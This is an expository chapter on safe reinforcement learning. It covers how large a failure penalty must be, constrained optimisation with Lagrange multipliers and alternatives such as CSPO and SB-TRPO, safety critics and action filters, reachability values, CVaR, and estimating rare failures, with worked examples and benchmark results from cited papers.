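Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for choosing at random, scaled by a temperature α, so their best policies give every action some probability, as Boltzmann exploration does. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. With two actions, keeping the probability of the fatal one below one in a million requires a gap of about 13.8α between their values, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee that, above a finite penalty threshold, the most probable action in every state is the one favoured by the constrained problem's solution. A designer can therefore train with randomness and then deploy only the most probable actions.

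The randomness also has a benefit. In the same paper, agents trained at higher temperatures stayed further from failure, because states with few safe actions leave little room for random choice. They also withstood more disturbance in tests. But a one-legged hopping robot trained with a penalty of 500 and a high temperature learned two behaviours, one of which was to stand still.

### The bound in a working algorithm

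Thomas and colleagues built their bound into Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the algorithm described earlier, which learns from short simulated runs. The algorithm recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, taking H to be the length of the simulated runs, so nobody has to choose C by hand. The critic assigns every failed state a value of −C/(1 − γ). With their settings of H = 10 and γ = 0.99, rewards from 0 to 1 would give a one-off penalty of about 11. The calculation is correct only if the runs are at least as long as the true time to failure, which the designer doesn't know.

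The experiments used four simulated robots, with five training runs for each method. Three of the robots had to avoid falling over, and the fourth, a running cheetah, had to keep its head off the ground. To check whether SMBPO's advantage over model-free methods came from its simulations alone, the team ran a version with C = 0, which keeps the simulations but has no penalty. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations, so the penalty did contribute.

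The team also fixed C at several values. Larger values produced substantially fewer violations, but the robots' rewards rose more slowly. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes the best policy, not how long it takes to find. During training there was no threshold beyond which raising the penalty stopped making a difference.

The theorem for SMBPO doesn't quite cover the program the team ran. It assumes that the agent trains several models of the world and uses the most pessimistic one, but the team's critic used the average of the models because the pessimistic version seemed to discourage exploration. SMBPO is also based on soft actor-critic, so its policy always gives fatal actions some probability. Its results are evidence that the formula gives a sensible penalty, but not that the trained robots are safe.

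### What goes wrong with very large penalties

An agent has to find the best policy by trial and error, and penalties discourage it from trying things. A designer who chooses an enormous penalty to be sure it is large enough may therefore make the best policy harder to find, even if larger penalties never harm that policy.

Even a tiny penalty can stop agents from reaching the goal. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Without a penalty, agents with six different network designs succeeded in 6 to 20% of test episodes. The team then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy stayed the same, because an agent that follows the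 path is never penalised, but success fell to zero for all six designs. The agents had learned to stay on known safe squares until the episode ended after 128 steps.

The team repeated the test with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares. Success for the two best designs rose to between 55 and 59%, even though one version of the bonus was only about a third the size of the penalty. So the agents needed a reason to move rather than compensation for the penalty, since they had not yet learned that a reward existed. A comparable penalty in a different maze caused no such collapse, because every move there was penalised and the agent could not wait anywhere without a penalty.

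A large penalty can keep an agent from doing its task at all. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply raised the collision penalty in a button-pressing task, and robots trained with a standard method for learning varied behaviours never touched the button and earned almost no reward. Robots that started from movements already known to reach the button still solved the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that received heavy penalties early in training and, under a very strict limit on violations, learned not to move.

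Large penalties also make values harder to learn. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the agent's total discounted reward is at most 100. For the one-off penalty of 2.3 million in the table, a 0.01% error in the network's estimate is 230, more than twice that maximum. Near dangerous states, the network's errors can therefore exceed the differences in value between good and bad ways of doing the task.

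Critics usually learn by reducing the squared error of their estimates, which makes this worse. Suppose a batch of 256 examples contains one fall where the critic's estimate is off by 1,000 and 255 ordinary steps where it is off by 1. The fall adds 1,000,000 to the total squared error and the other steps add 255 in total, so the fall determines almost all of the update. The next batch may contain no falls, and its update then goes in another direction. *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights can make updates noisier in this way and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

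Some training programs avoid large numbers by clipping rewards, which means replacing any value outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. DeepMind's early Atari agents did this so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. Clipping to this range reduces penalties of 100 and 1,000 to 1, so raising a penalty above 1 has no effect. By the bound above, with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a one-off penalty of 1 falls just short of the worst-case requirement even if failure comes one step after the mistake. Dividing all rewards by the same number avoids this problem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But if a penalty of 1,000 becomes 1, a reward of 1 becomes 0.001, which may be hard for the critic to detect.

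### Finding a penalty that is just large enough

Designers therefore want the smallest penalty that works, and they usually look for it by trial and error. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints instead of fixed penalties, points out that each trial is a full training run and that a penalty weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the other terms in the objective. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives a simple example. After the experimenters lowered the cost of falling into a hole, they had to raise the weight on costs to get similar behaviour.

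A weight that suits one task may also fail on another. Thomas and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for several rival methods to make the comparison fair. One of these methods did best with 1,000 on two of the robots and with 1 on the other two.

A designer can also tie the penalty to the discount factor. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a critic only for safety, which receives 1 for every safe step and a one-off penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for failing. The critic's values are then easy to interpret, because each one implies a minimum for the expected time to failure. With γ = 0.99, for example, the penalty is 100, and a value of 50 implies an average of at least 138 steps before failure. In pole-balancing tests, changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 did not significantly change the return or the number of failures.

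Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, have the agent work out the penalty for itself. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Their Minmax penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D / K,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is a bigger loss. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the task from any state. K, which they call controllability, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. For a task with fixed results K is 1, and with rewards from 0 to 1 the penalty is then D, much like the limit of H in the table. If results are so random that K is 0.1, the penalty is ten times as large.

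This penalty is better read as a worst case. The paper describes it as the exact threshold, below which the best policy is always unsafe, but a smaller penalty can be enough. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, could wander for 50 steps before the task ends, and always has an exit one step away. The formula gives a penalty of 50, but any penalty above 1 makes the exit better than a neighbouring pool of lava.

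Calculating D and K would require knowing how every policy performs, so the agent instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values its critic has predicted so far. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward there with this penalty.

The team tested the rule on a small grid with a pool of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones let agents end up in the lava and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the team made the moves more random. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The failure rate was much lower with the learned penalty than with a standard algorithm or with two methods that explicitly limit unsafe behaviour, even though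 the team had set their limit to zero. The robot also earned less reward because it took longer, safer routes.

The rule can raise the penalty but never lower it. Each time the agent fails, the penalty can reduce the lowest predicted value, which raises the next penalty. Where some failures are unavoidable, the penalty may therefore keep growing and bring back the problems of very large penalties. The method also applies only to failures that end the task, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a designer may want a robot to try harder to avoid hitting a baby than breaking a vase, and suggest giving smaller penalties to milder failures. With a smaller penalty, the agent may again get a higher return by failing than by avoiding the failure.

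## Estimating cost and risk separately from reward

When penalties are part of the reward, the designer has to decide before training how many clean patches offset one fall. It is often easier to set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find the penalty's weight relative to the reward. To do that, the agent has to record the reward and the cost separately at each step.

With a cost of 1 per fall, cleaning the dirty strip on the top stair has an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 0.1. If the owner weights each unit of cost by λ, cleaning is worth 5 − 0.1λ, so the robot should turn back once λ exceeds 50, the same break-even point as before. But the 10% risk is now visible, and the owner can change λ without the robot relearning either estimate.

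### Maximising reward within a budget

A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on cost instead of a price. Among all policies whose expected total cost J_c stays within a budget d, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected return J:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The total cost is the sum c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, and a task can have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. A second critic, the cost critic, estimates this sum. Its Bellman equation has the same form as the one for reward:

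Q_c(s,a) = E[c + γQ_c(s′,a′)],

where a′ is the action the current policy takes in the next state. A cost therefore spreads backwards step by step, as a penalty does. Because the equation averages over the policy's own actions, as SARSA does, a safe exit that the agent sometimes misses does not bring the estimate down to zero.

Many algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price λ that changes during training. In PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method of this kind, each round has four steps:

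1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs separately.
2. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from the batch.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high A − λA_c, where A is the advantage in reward and A_c is the same quantity for cost.
4. The price rises if the agent overspent and falls if it underspent: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

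### Why the price keeps moving

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between X, which earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and Y, which earns 6 at a cost of 0. The expected cost per episode can be at most 1. If the agent picks X with probability x, its expected return is 6 + 4x and its expected cost is 2x, so x can be at most one half. The best policy picks X and Y with equal probability, for an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of 1.

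With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, X is worth 10 − 2λ and Y is worth 6. Below λ = 2, the agent always picks X and incurs twice the cost the budget allows. Above 2, it always picks Y and gives up 2 units of return that it could have earned within the budget. At exactly 2, X, Y and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer the equal mix to always picking X. No fixed penalty therefore guarantees that the agent will use the full budget without exceeding it. This problem disappears when the budget is zero, because Y is then the best policy and the agent picks it at any penalty above 2.

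Adjusting the penalty weight λ after each round doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 0.3, and the agent always picks the better option at the current λ. It picks X for seven rounds, exceeding the budget by 1 each time, until λ reaches 2.1. It then picks Y, which is 1 under budget, so λ falls back to 1.8 and the agent alternates between X and Y from then on. Over these later rounds, it meets the budget on average and earns an average reward of 8. But its owner has to deploy a single policy, and the last one either always picks X or always picks Y.

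Neural-network policies also take time to adapt when λ changes. If the agent always changed policy five rounds late, λ would climb to 3.6 before the agent gave up X, then fall to 0.3 before the agent went back to it. The agent would spend eleven rounds in a row over budget, then eleven under budget.

*CSPO* addresses this lag by adding an extra penalty weight on cost only while the policy exceeds its cost limit. The extra weight is a constant α, between 0 and 1, times the excess cost, divided by the square of the cost's steepness, which is how strongly the expected cost responds to a small change in the policy's parameters. A small extra weight is enough where the cost is steep, and a large one would overshoot, but a flatter cost needs a larger weight. With this scaling, a small training step of a given size removes about the same fraction of the excess in both cases. The extra weight is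 zero within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

The evaluation of CSPO used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks that record cost separately from reward. In the navigation tasks, robots have to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazards. In the velocity tasks, they have to move forward without going too fast. With a budget of 25 units of cost per episode, CSPO earned the highest return among the methods that kept within the budget on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal, it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than CSPO, 27.7 against 27.1, but its cost of 26.8 was over the budget. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, an older method, FOCOPS, earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, while CSPO earned 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

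On the navigation tasks, the agents that performed well used nearly their whole cost budget. An agent with a budget of 25 learns to incur about 24 units of cost, because avoiding that cost would reduce its reward.

### When the budget is zero

If any violation is unacceptable, the obvious choice is d = 0. Costs are never negative, so J_c − d can't be negative, and step 4 can only raise the Lagrange multiplier or leave it unchanged. One unlucky batch therefore raises it permanently. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it is too low, the agent is unsafe for a long time, and if it is too high, the agent stays overcautious.

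An older alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), doesn't weight cost against reward. It limits how far the policy can move in each update and looks for the highest reward within the cost limit. If no nearby policy meets that limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose a robot earns a reward by entering a room where one action is harmful and another is safe. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But entering less often also reduces cost, and the fastest way to reduce cost always includes entering somewhat less often. CPO therefore never raises the robot's chance of entering above its initial level, even after the robot has learned to behave safely inside.

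Each SB-TRPO update has to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in that step (75% in the main tests), and can use the remaining freedom to improve reward. In finite problems with exact updates, the policy's cost still converges to the lowest possible level, and its return converges to the best available at that level.

Wagner and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps with a budget of zero, repeating each test five times. They used the hardest level of the navigation tasks, which has the most hazards. These are some of the results for Point Goal:

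| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

Every method had a cost budget of zero, and none came close to meeting it. The two safest methods earned negative returns, so they avoided hazards largely by not doing the task. SB-TRPO earned a positive return but exceeded the budget in about a third of episodes. The SB-TRPO paper attributes the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy updates, which affect all these methods.

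Results were better on easier tasks. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation and had a return of 7.5, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 13 with violations in 19% of episodes. On the Hopper velocity task, SB-TRPO and CPO both reduced the cost to practically zero, with returns of 860 and 880. CUP had a return of 1,400, but only 72% of its episodes were free of violations. Near-zero cost was possible on both tasks, but with returns roughly 40% below the highest.

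Wagner and colleagues also gave the rival methods a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. Their rewards rose modestly on the harder tasks.

SB-TRPO achieved its main results without a cost critic. It used the costs that followed each action in the recorded episodes, which cut computing time by more than a factor of ten. A version with critics reached a similar balance of safety and reward after the team raised the required fraction from 75% to 80%. When a simulator produces 20,000 steps per round, averaging the recorded costs directly may be good enough.

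### Estimating the chance of failure

A cost critic adds up harm, so it treats 25 units of cost in every episode the same as 250 units in one episode out of ten. If a single failure is already a disaster, the number to estimate is the chance that it happens at all. A safety critic does this. Let f′ be 1 if the present step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then

Q_fail(s,a) = E[ f′ + (1 − f′)γQ_fail(s′,a′) ].

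The factor (1 − f′) stops the count at the first failure. With γ = 1, the equation gives the probability that the agent will ever fail if it takes action a and then follows its policy. With γ = 0.9, the values for the robot on the ramp are 1 for rolling on from C, 0.9 for rolling on from B, and 0.81 for taking the ramp at A.

All three actions are certain to lead to a fall, so only the first of these values is a true probability. Discounting mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. With γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen on the hundredth step has a value of 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of failing immediately. Designers accept this because a γ below 1 guarantees that the equation has a single solution and that repeated updates approach it.

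*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a version of this critic where f ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how serious the violation is. The algorithm calculates one direction of policy change that raises reward and another that lowers risk, instead of weighting risk against reward. If the two conflict, it removes from each direction the part that works against the other, then combines what remains. With exact calculations and small enough steps, every such update both raises the return and lowers the risk.

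The first test of the method was a car braking in front of an obstacle, where the correct answer is known. The critic's boundary between safe and unrecoverable combinations of speed and distance closely followed the true one, except in regions the car had rarely visited. The trained policy stopped in time from all 15 test positions, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time from every position, but its average cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and a penalty-based method called P3O each failed to stop in time from at least one position.

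Hao and colleagues measured the share of episodes that included a violation on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their method had a violation rate of 0.48% on CarGoal, with a return of 28.6, and 0.30% on DoggoGoal, with a return of 25.1. The highest returns among the other methods on these two tasks were 30.7 and 25.7, with violation rates of 6.6% and 4.8%. Their method therefore brought violations close to zero, with returns 7% and 2% lower. On PointGoal, it had the highest return, 23.7, but a violation rate of 4.9%. On RacecarGoal, it had a violation rate of 4.5% and a return of 13.9, while CPO had a violation rate of 26% and a return of 17.7.

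These figures are far better than those of Wagner and colleagues, but the tests probably differed in difficulty, since the returns on PointGoal are about ten times as high. The older methods may also have been given a positive budget, which could explain why CPO violated the limit in 50% of PointGoal episodes here but in only 14% of episodes in the zero-budget test. A method that uses such a budget will look worse than one that tries to eliminate risk.

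### Replacing or correcting actions

A safety critic can also be used to filter the policy's actions before the robot carries them out. The critic estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the filter replaces the action if the estimate is above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, a robot vacuum would turn back instead of cleaning the dirty strip if the critic estimated the risk of cleaning it at 10%.

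Two methods from around 2020 set the pattern for later work. According to *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL) first trains a critic to predict failure, then uses it to restrict the policy while the agent learns a new task. Recovery RL adds a recovery policy, leaving the task policy to maximise reward.

The same paper, from 2024, describes a filter that needs no separate probability estimate. A safety agent learns by ordinary Q-learning from a reward that is positive in safe states and strongly negative on failure. The penalty grows during an episode by just enough to cancel the discounting since the start. Every irrecoverable state therefore has a true value below zero, however far off the failure is, and every state from which the agent can stay safe has a value above zero. The filter allows the task policy's action if its safety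 value is above a threshold and otherwise uses the action with the highest safety value instead.

A threshold of zero would keep the agent safe forever if the values were exact, but it may not with learned values, so the designer raises the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. In a test with a simulated car that had to drive around a forbidden area, a search over settings gave a threshold of 67.38. The filtered car had no violations and earned more reward than any other method without violations. But choosing the threshold this way relies on testing, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

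Replacing an action outright can make a robot's movement jerky. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, adjust the action instead. Their critic estimates the chance that a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. It learns from recorded runs, with each moment labelled by whether the robot fell within those H steps. If a proposed action would lower the estimate too much, a filter shifts the motor commands in the direction that raises it fastest, by about the smallest amount needed.

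The filter makes a smaller correction when several separately trained critics disagree. This stops it from relying on a bad estimate, but the robot may get less help in unfamiliar situations, where disagreement is most likely.

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions once the filter is added, and the corrections take the robot into situations for which it has no training. Ju and colleagues therefore keep the filter on during training and penalise the policy for proposing actions far from the corrected ones. In simulations on flat and uneven ground, their robot stayed up more often than one trained with PPO alone when the researchers disturbed its actions or pushed it. PPO's success rate collapsed even with infrequent disturbances to its actions.

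A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Using 50 steps made the critic harder to train and the robot too cautious. But limiting the risk over half a second doesn't ensure a low risk over a long run. If each half-second carries an independent 1% chance of a fall, the robot has a 70% chance of falling within a minute.

### The worst moment of a path

Failure probabilities don't account for near misses. A vacuum that stops a centimetre from the stairs and one that stays a metre away are both labelled "safe". If the designer can measure how far each state is from failure, the agent can learn from these differences. Let g(s) be this safety margin, positive when the state is safe and negative when the agent has failed. A reachability value estimates the lowest margin on the rest of the path.

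Suppose one path has margins of 5, 2, 0.5 and 3 metres, and another has a margin of 2 metres throughout. The first has the higher total, 10.5 against 8, but its worst moment is 0.5 metres, so by reachability the second is safer. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy replaces the sum with a minimum:

V_safe(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[V_safe(s′)] }.

When outcomes are certain, this value approaches the lowest future margin as γ approaches 1. At lower values of γ, it can be positive, indicating safety, even when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a robot has a margin of 3 until it suddenly fails with a margin of −1. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.6 one step before the failure, −0.24 two steps before, and +0.08 three steps before. With γ = 0.99, the value stays negative up to 28 steps before the failure. As with penalties, the designer has to match the discount factor to the time to failure.

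*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting a budget for the highest cost in an episode and enforcing it with a multiplier can fail even in a tiny problem. An agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and then face the same choice again. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the expected highest cost in an episode must not exceed 0.4. If the agent stops with probability p at each step, the expected highest cost is 0.5(1 − p), because a single decision to continue sets the highest cost at 0.5. So p must be at least 0.2, and the best return is 25.7.

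No price leads the agent to this policy. Below a price of 152, the agent does best by always continuing, and above 152, by stopping at once. In the example of X and Y, the right mixture at least tied for best at the right price. Here, at 152, the two extremes each have an adjusted value of 64.8, while the mixture has only 25.7. Such a gap can't occur in a standard constrained Markov decision process if some policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

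The gap depends on the agent choosing afresh at every step. Suppose it instead made one random choice at the start, so that it always continued in 80% of episodes and stopped at once in the rest. Its expected highest cost would also be 0.4, and its return would be 64.8. But most algorithms train policies that cannot keep to a random choice made at the start of an episode.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the multiplier with a switch. In each round, the algorithm tries to reduce the worst-moment cost if it is too far above its limit, and otherwise tries to increase reward. The designer still has to tune a scaling constant for the switch. The researchers set it to 25 for a pole-balancing task and 30,000 for a running robot.

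Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a price by combining reward and safety in one action value. One critic learns V_safe for the current policy in its action-value form, Q_safe. A second learns a joint value, which, leaving out the disturbances they also model, is

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + E[max Q(s′,a′)], Q_safe(s,a) }.

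The safety value caps how much future reward can count. If an action leads to failure, Q_safe is negative and no later reward can make the action attractive. The cap should have no effect in safe states, so the designer multiplies the margins by a large number. The paper's formula gives a multiplier of about 1,000 when γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and the smallest safety value is 0.1. A multiplier this large can make training unstable, so in practice the designer has to find the largest one that works.

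Rao and colleagues tested their algorithm, JointSAC, on eleven simulated tasks with a budget of zero, while a trained adversary disturbed the robots. They ran 1,500 test episodes per task. The average cost was never above 0.03, and JointSAC earned the highest return on six of the tasks. On a seventh, balancing a pendulum, it was within 0.1% of the best. On the other four, a rival earned more but also had a higher cost:

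| Task | JointSAC: return, cost | Highest-earning rival: return, cost | Return given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-v4 | 2,870, 0.00 | PPO-Lagrangian: 3,963, 0.25 | 28% |
| Ant velocity, v0 | 941, 0.00 | SAC-Lagrangian: 1,252, 0.12 | 25% |
| HalfCheetah velocity, v0 | 1,783, 0.00 | SAC-Lagrangian: 2,256, 0.15 | 21% |
| HalfCheetah velocity, v1 | 2,238, 0.00 | PPO-Lagrangian: 2,296, 0.36 | 3% |

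The comparison also included a filter that intervened only near the edge of the safe region. It had an average cost of 0.05 or less on nine of the tasks but usually earned much less reward than JointSAC, for example 1,170 against 3,267 on Hopper-v4. A policy that ignores safety keeps triggering such a filter, whereas JointSAC's policy learns to earn reward away from the edge.

These are the lowest costs in the recent comparisons, but the tasks involve staying upright and keeping below a speed limit, for which a margin is easy to define. None involves navigating among scattered hazards, where SB-TRPO still had violations in about a third of episodes. The method also assumes the agent can observe the full state, and its safety proof no longer holds once neural networks approximate the values.

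### What an average hides

The cost critic and the safety critic both estimate averages. A 1% chance of losing 90 has an average loss of 0.9, so an agent that minimises average cost will choose that gamble over a certain loss of 1. With a budget of 0.95, the gamble is the only option the agent is allowed to take.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad outcomes. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. For the worst 5%, the sure loss still has a value of 1. In the gamble, one case in five among the worst 5% is a loss of 90 and the rest are losses of 0, so the CVaR is 18. For the worst 1% it is 90, and for α = 1 it is the ordinary average of 0.9. The sure loss therefore looks better at every α below 0.9. For a loss L, the formula is

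CVaR_α(L) = min over w of { w + E[max(L − w, 0)] / α }.

The best w is the value at risk, the threshold at which the worst cases begin. In the gamble with α = 5%, w is 0, so the formula gives 0.9/0.05 = 18.

To compute this number, the agent needs an estimate of how losses are distributed, such as a set of quantiles, because an ordinary critic estimates only the average loss from each state. The agent may also need to track its losses so far, since whether an episode is among the worst 5% depends on the episode's whole history, not only the present state.

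Estimating CVaR also takes many more episodes than estimating an average. Out of 10,000 episodes, only 500 are in the worst 5%, and the rest mainly help locate the threshold. If the level is as small as the chance of disaster, the estimate can miss the disaster completely. In 100 trials of the gamble, the loss of 90 has a 37% chance of never occurring. The estimated CVaR is then 0 at every level, and the gamble looks better than the sure loss.

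Ju and colleagues apply CVaR to the predictions of several critics instead of to the losses in different episodes. If five critics' estimates of the chance of staying up are 95, 94, 93, 90 and 40%, the average is 82%, but the filter uses the average of the lowest two, which is 65%. This protects the robot from a few overconfident critics. It doesn't help if all five learned from the same runs and none of those runs included the kind of fall that is about to happen.

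## Rare penalties and the number of failures needed to learn

When failures are rare, an agent can gather a lot of experience and still learn very little about the penalty. Suppose a shortcut gains a robot 0.05 per episode but causes a fall, with a penalty of 1,000, once in 10,000 episodes. The expected penalty is 0.1 per episode, so the shortcut loses 0.05 on average. Falls are this rare even before the robot has learned to avoid them.

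If the robot takes the shortcut 10,000 times, it has a 37% chance of never falling (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). Its average result is then +0.05, so it learns a positive value for the shortcut. It also has a 37% chance of falling exactly once, which gives the correct average of −0.05. In the remaining 26% of cases, it falls more than once and overestimates the danger.

Ten times as much experience helps less than one might expect. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the typical relative error of an estimated failure rate as

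√((1 − μ)/(μN)),

where μ is the true rate and N is the number of tries. After 100,000 tries the error is still about 32%. The shortcut would break even at 5 falls in 100,000 tries, and about 3% of robots would see 4 or fewer and still think it profitable.

For small μ, the error is roughly 1/√(μN), where μN is the expected number of failures. Ten failures give an error of about 32% and a hundred give 10%, however rare the failures are. The robot therefore needs about a million tries, and a hundred falls, to measure the shortcut's failure rate to within 10%. For a failure rate of one in a billion, Corso and colleagues say that 10¹¹ samples are needed.

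These figures assume that the agent gives every try equal weight. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, one fall takes the shortcut's estimate from 0.05 to about −10. If the robot keeps taking the shortcut, the estimate becomes positive again after about 530 safe tries, but falls are 10,000 tries apart on average. The estimate is therefore wrongly positive about 95% of the time, however long training lasts.

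If n independent tries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce at least one failure in about 95% of runs of n tries. After 10,000 tries without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, so the shortcut could be worth anything from +0.05 to −0.25. Showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 tries without a failure. An ordinary action value is only the average, +0.05, and doesn't show this uncertainty.

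### Learning that an action must never be taken

An owner who won't accept any risk of a fall needs much less evidence. One fall proves that the shortcut can cause falls, and the robot doesn't have to learn how often it does.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) builds on this difference. In its simplest setting, each action has a fixed chance μ of causing damage, which may be zero. The agent keeps trying all the actions and permanently discards any that causes damage, the first time it does so. It never discards a safe action, and it discards an unsafe one after 1/μ tries on average. The expected number of times it uses unsafe actions, which the paper calls exposure, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over those actions.

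If three actions fail once in 10, once in 100 and once in 10,000 tries, this bound is 10,110 tries, nearly all of them due to the rarest failure. The agent fails at most three times, once per unsafe action. It tries the shortcut 10,000 times on average, gaining 500 and incurring a penalty of 1,000, for a net loss of 500. Measuring the shortcut's failure rate to within 10% would result in a net loss of 50,000.

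However, the agent can't tell when it has found all the unsafe actions. An action that fails once in a million tries looks just like a safe one for a long time. Calculating how long the agent must keep trying requires knowing the lowest failure rate among the unsafe actions.

The advantage also shrinks if the owner tolerates some failures. The agent then has to compare an action's failure rate with the limit, and Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that is updated after each try. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 tries and the agent should keep actions that fail at most half as often. If it may wrongly discard 5% of those actions, the paper's bound on the average number of tries needed to reject an action just over the limit is about 155,000, which would include about 16 failures instead of one. The test provides no guarantee for actions with failure rates between half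 the limit and the limit.

For tasks with many states, the agent permanently marks unsafe state-action pairs, using essentially the same rule as the danger flags in Ameloot's A-learning. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × (n/ρ) × log(n + 1),

where n is the number of state-action pairs, L is the longest delay before an unsafe choice can reveal its damage, and ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. For the robot vacuum with 16,000 pairs, a delay of 2 steps and ρ = 0.0001, this gives about 4.6 billion samples. The paper describes the bound as loose, but it shows that a finite number can still be too large for a real robot.

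The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a damage signal that is always visible, and an agent that can survive its failures. It also assumes the agent can sample any state-action pair on demand, which in practice usually requires a simulator. Like A-learning, the method is useful only where perfect avoidance is possible.

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to steer round an obstacle. The robot first spent two million episodes learning which actions were unsafe. It then reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning, without this earlier training, reached the goal in only 49 runs after 20,000 episodes and the same number after 50,000.

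### Making failures common in simulation

If the designer has a simulator, the agent can experience as many failures as it needs. Training on artificially frequent failures would make the shortcut look far too dangerous, so the algorithm multiplies each outcome by a weight:

w = true probability / simulated probability.

This is importance sampling. Suppose the simulated robot falls on half its tries. Each fall has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so a penalty of 1,000 counts as 0.2. Since falls happen half the time, the average penalty is 0.1, the same as at the natural rate. A hundred simulated tries are enough to estimate this average to within about 10%, while the same precision at the natural rate takes a million.

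Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, brought this idea into temporal-difference learning for events that strike regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind. Their update multiplies the usual target by the weight:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)].

The algorithm also adjusts how often it simulates the event. It keeps running estimates of how much rare and ordinary events each contribute to a state's value, then simulates rare events at a rate equal to their share of the total contribution. For the shortcut, the penalty contributes 0.1 and the ordinary gain 0.05, so the robot should fall on two-thirds of its simulated tries.

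In tests on random problems with an event rate of 1 in 1,000, Frank and colleagues' method produced more accurate values than ordinary TD learning, even when TD learning was given 2,300 times as many steps. They then estimated the value of running a telecommunications network with no spare links, in which any broken link cuts off some traffic. Their method raised the daily chance of a failure from about 0.9% to 15.5%. Its estimates settled quickly, while those of TD learning fluctuated and took much longer to reach the same value.

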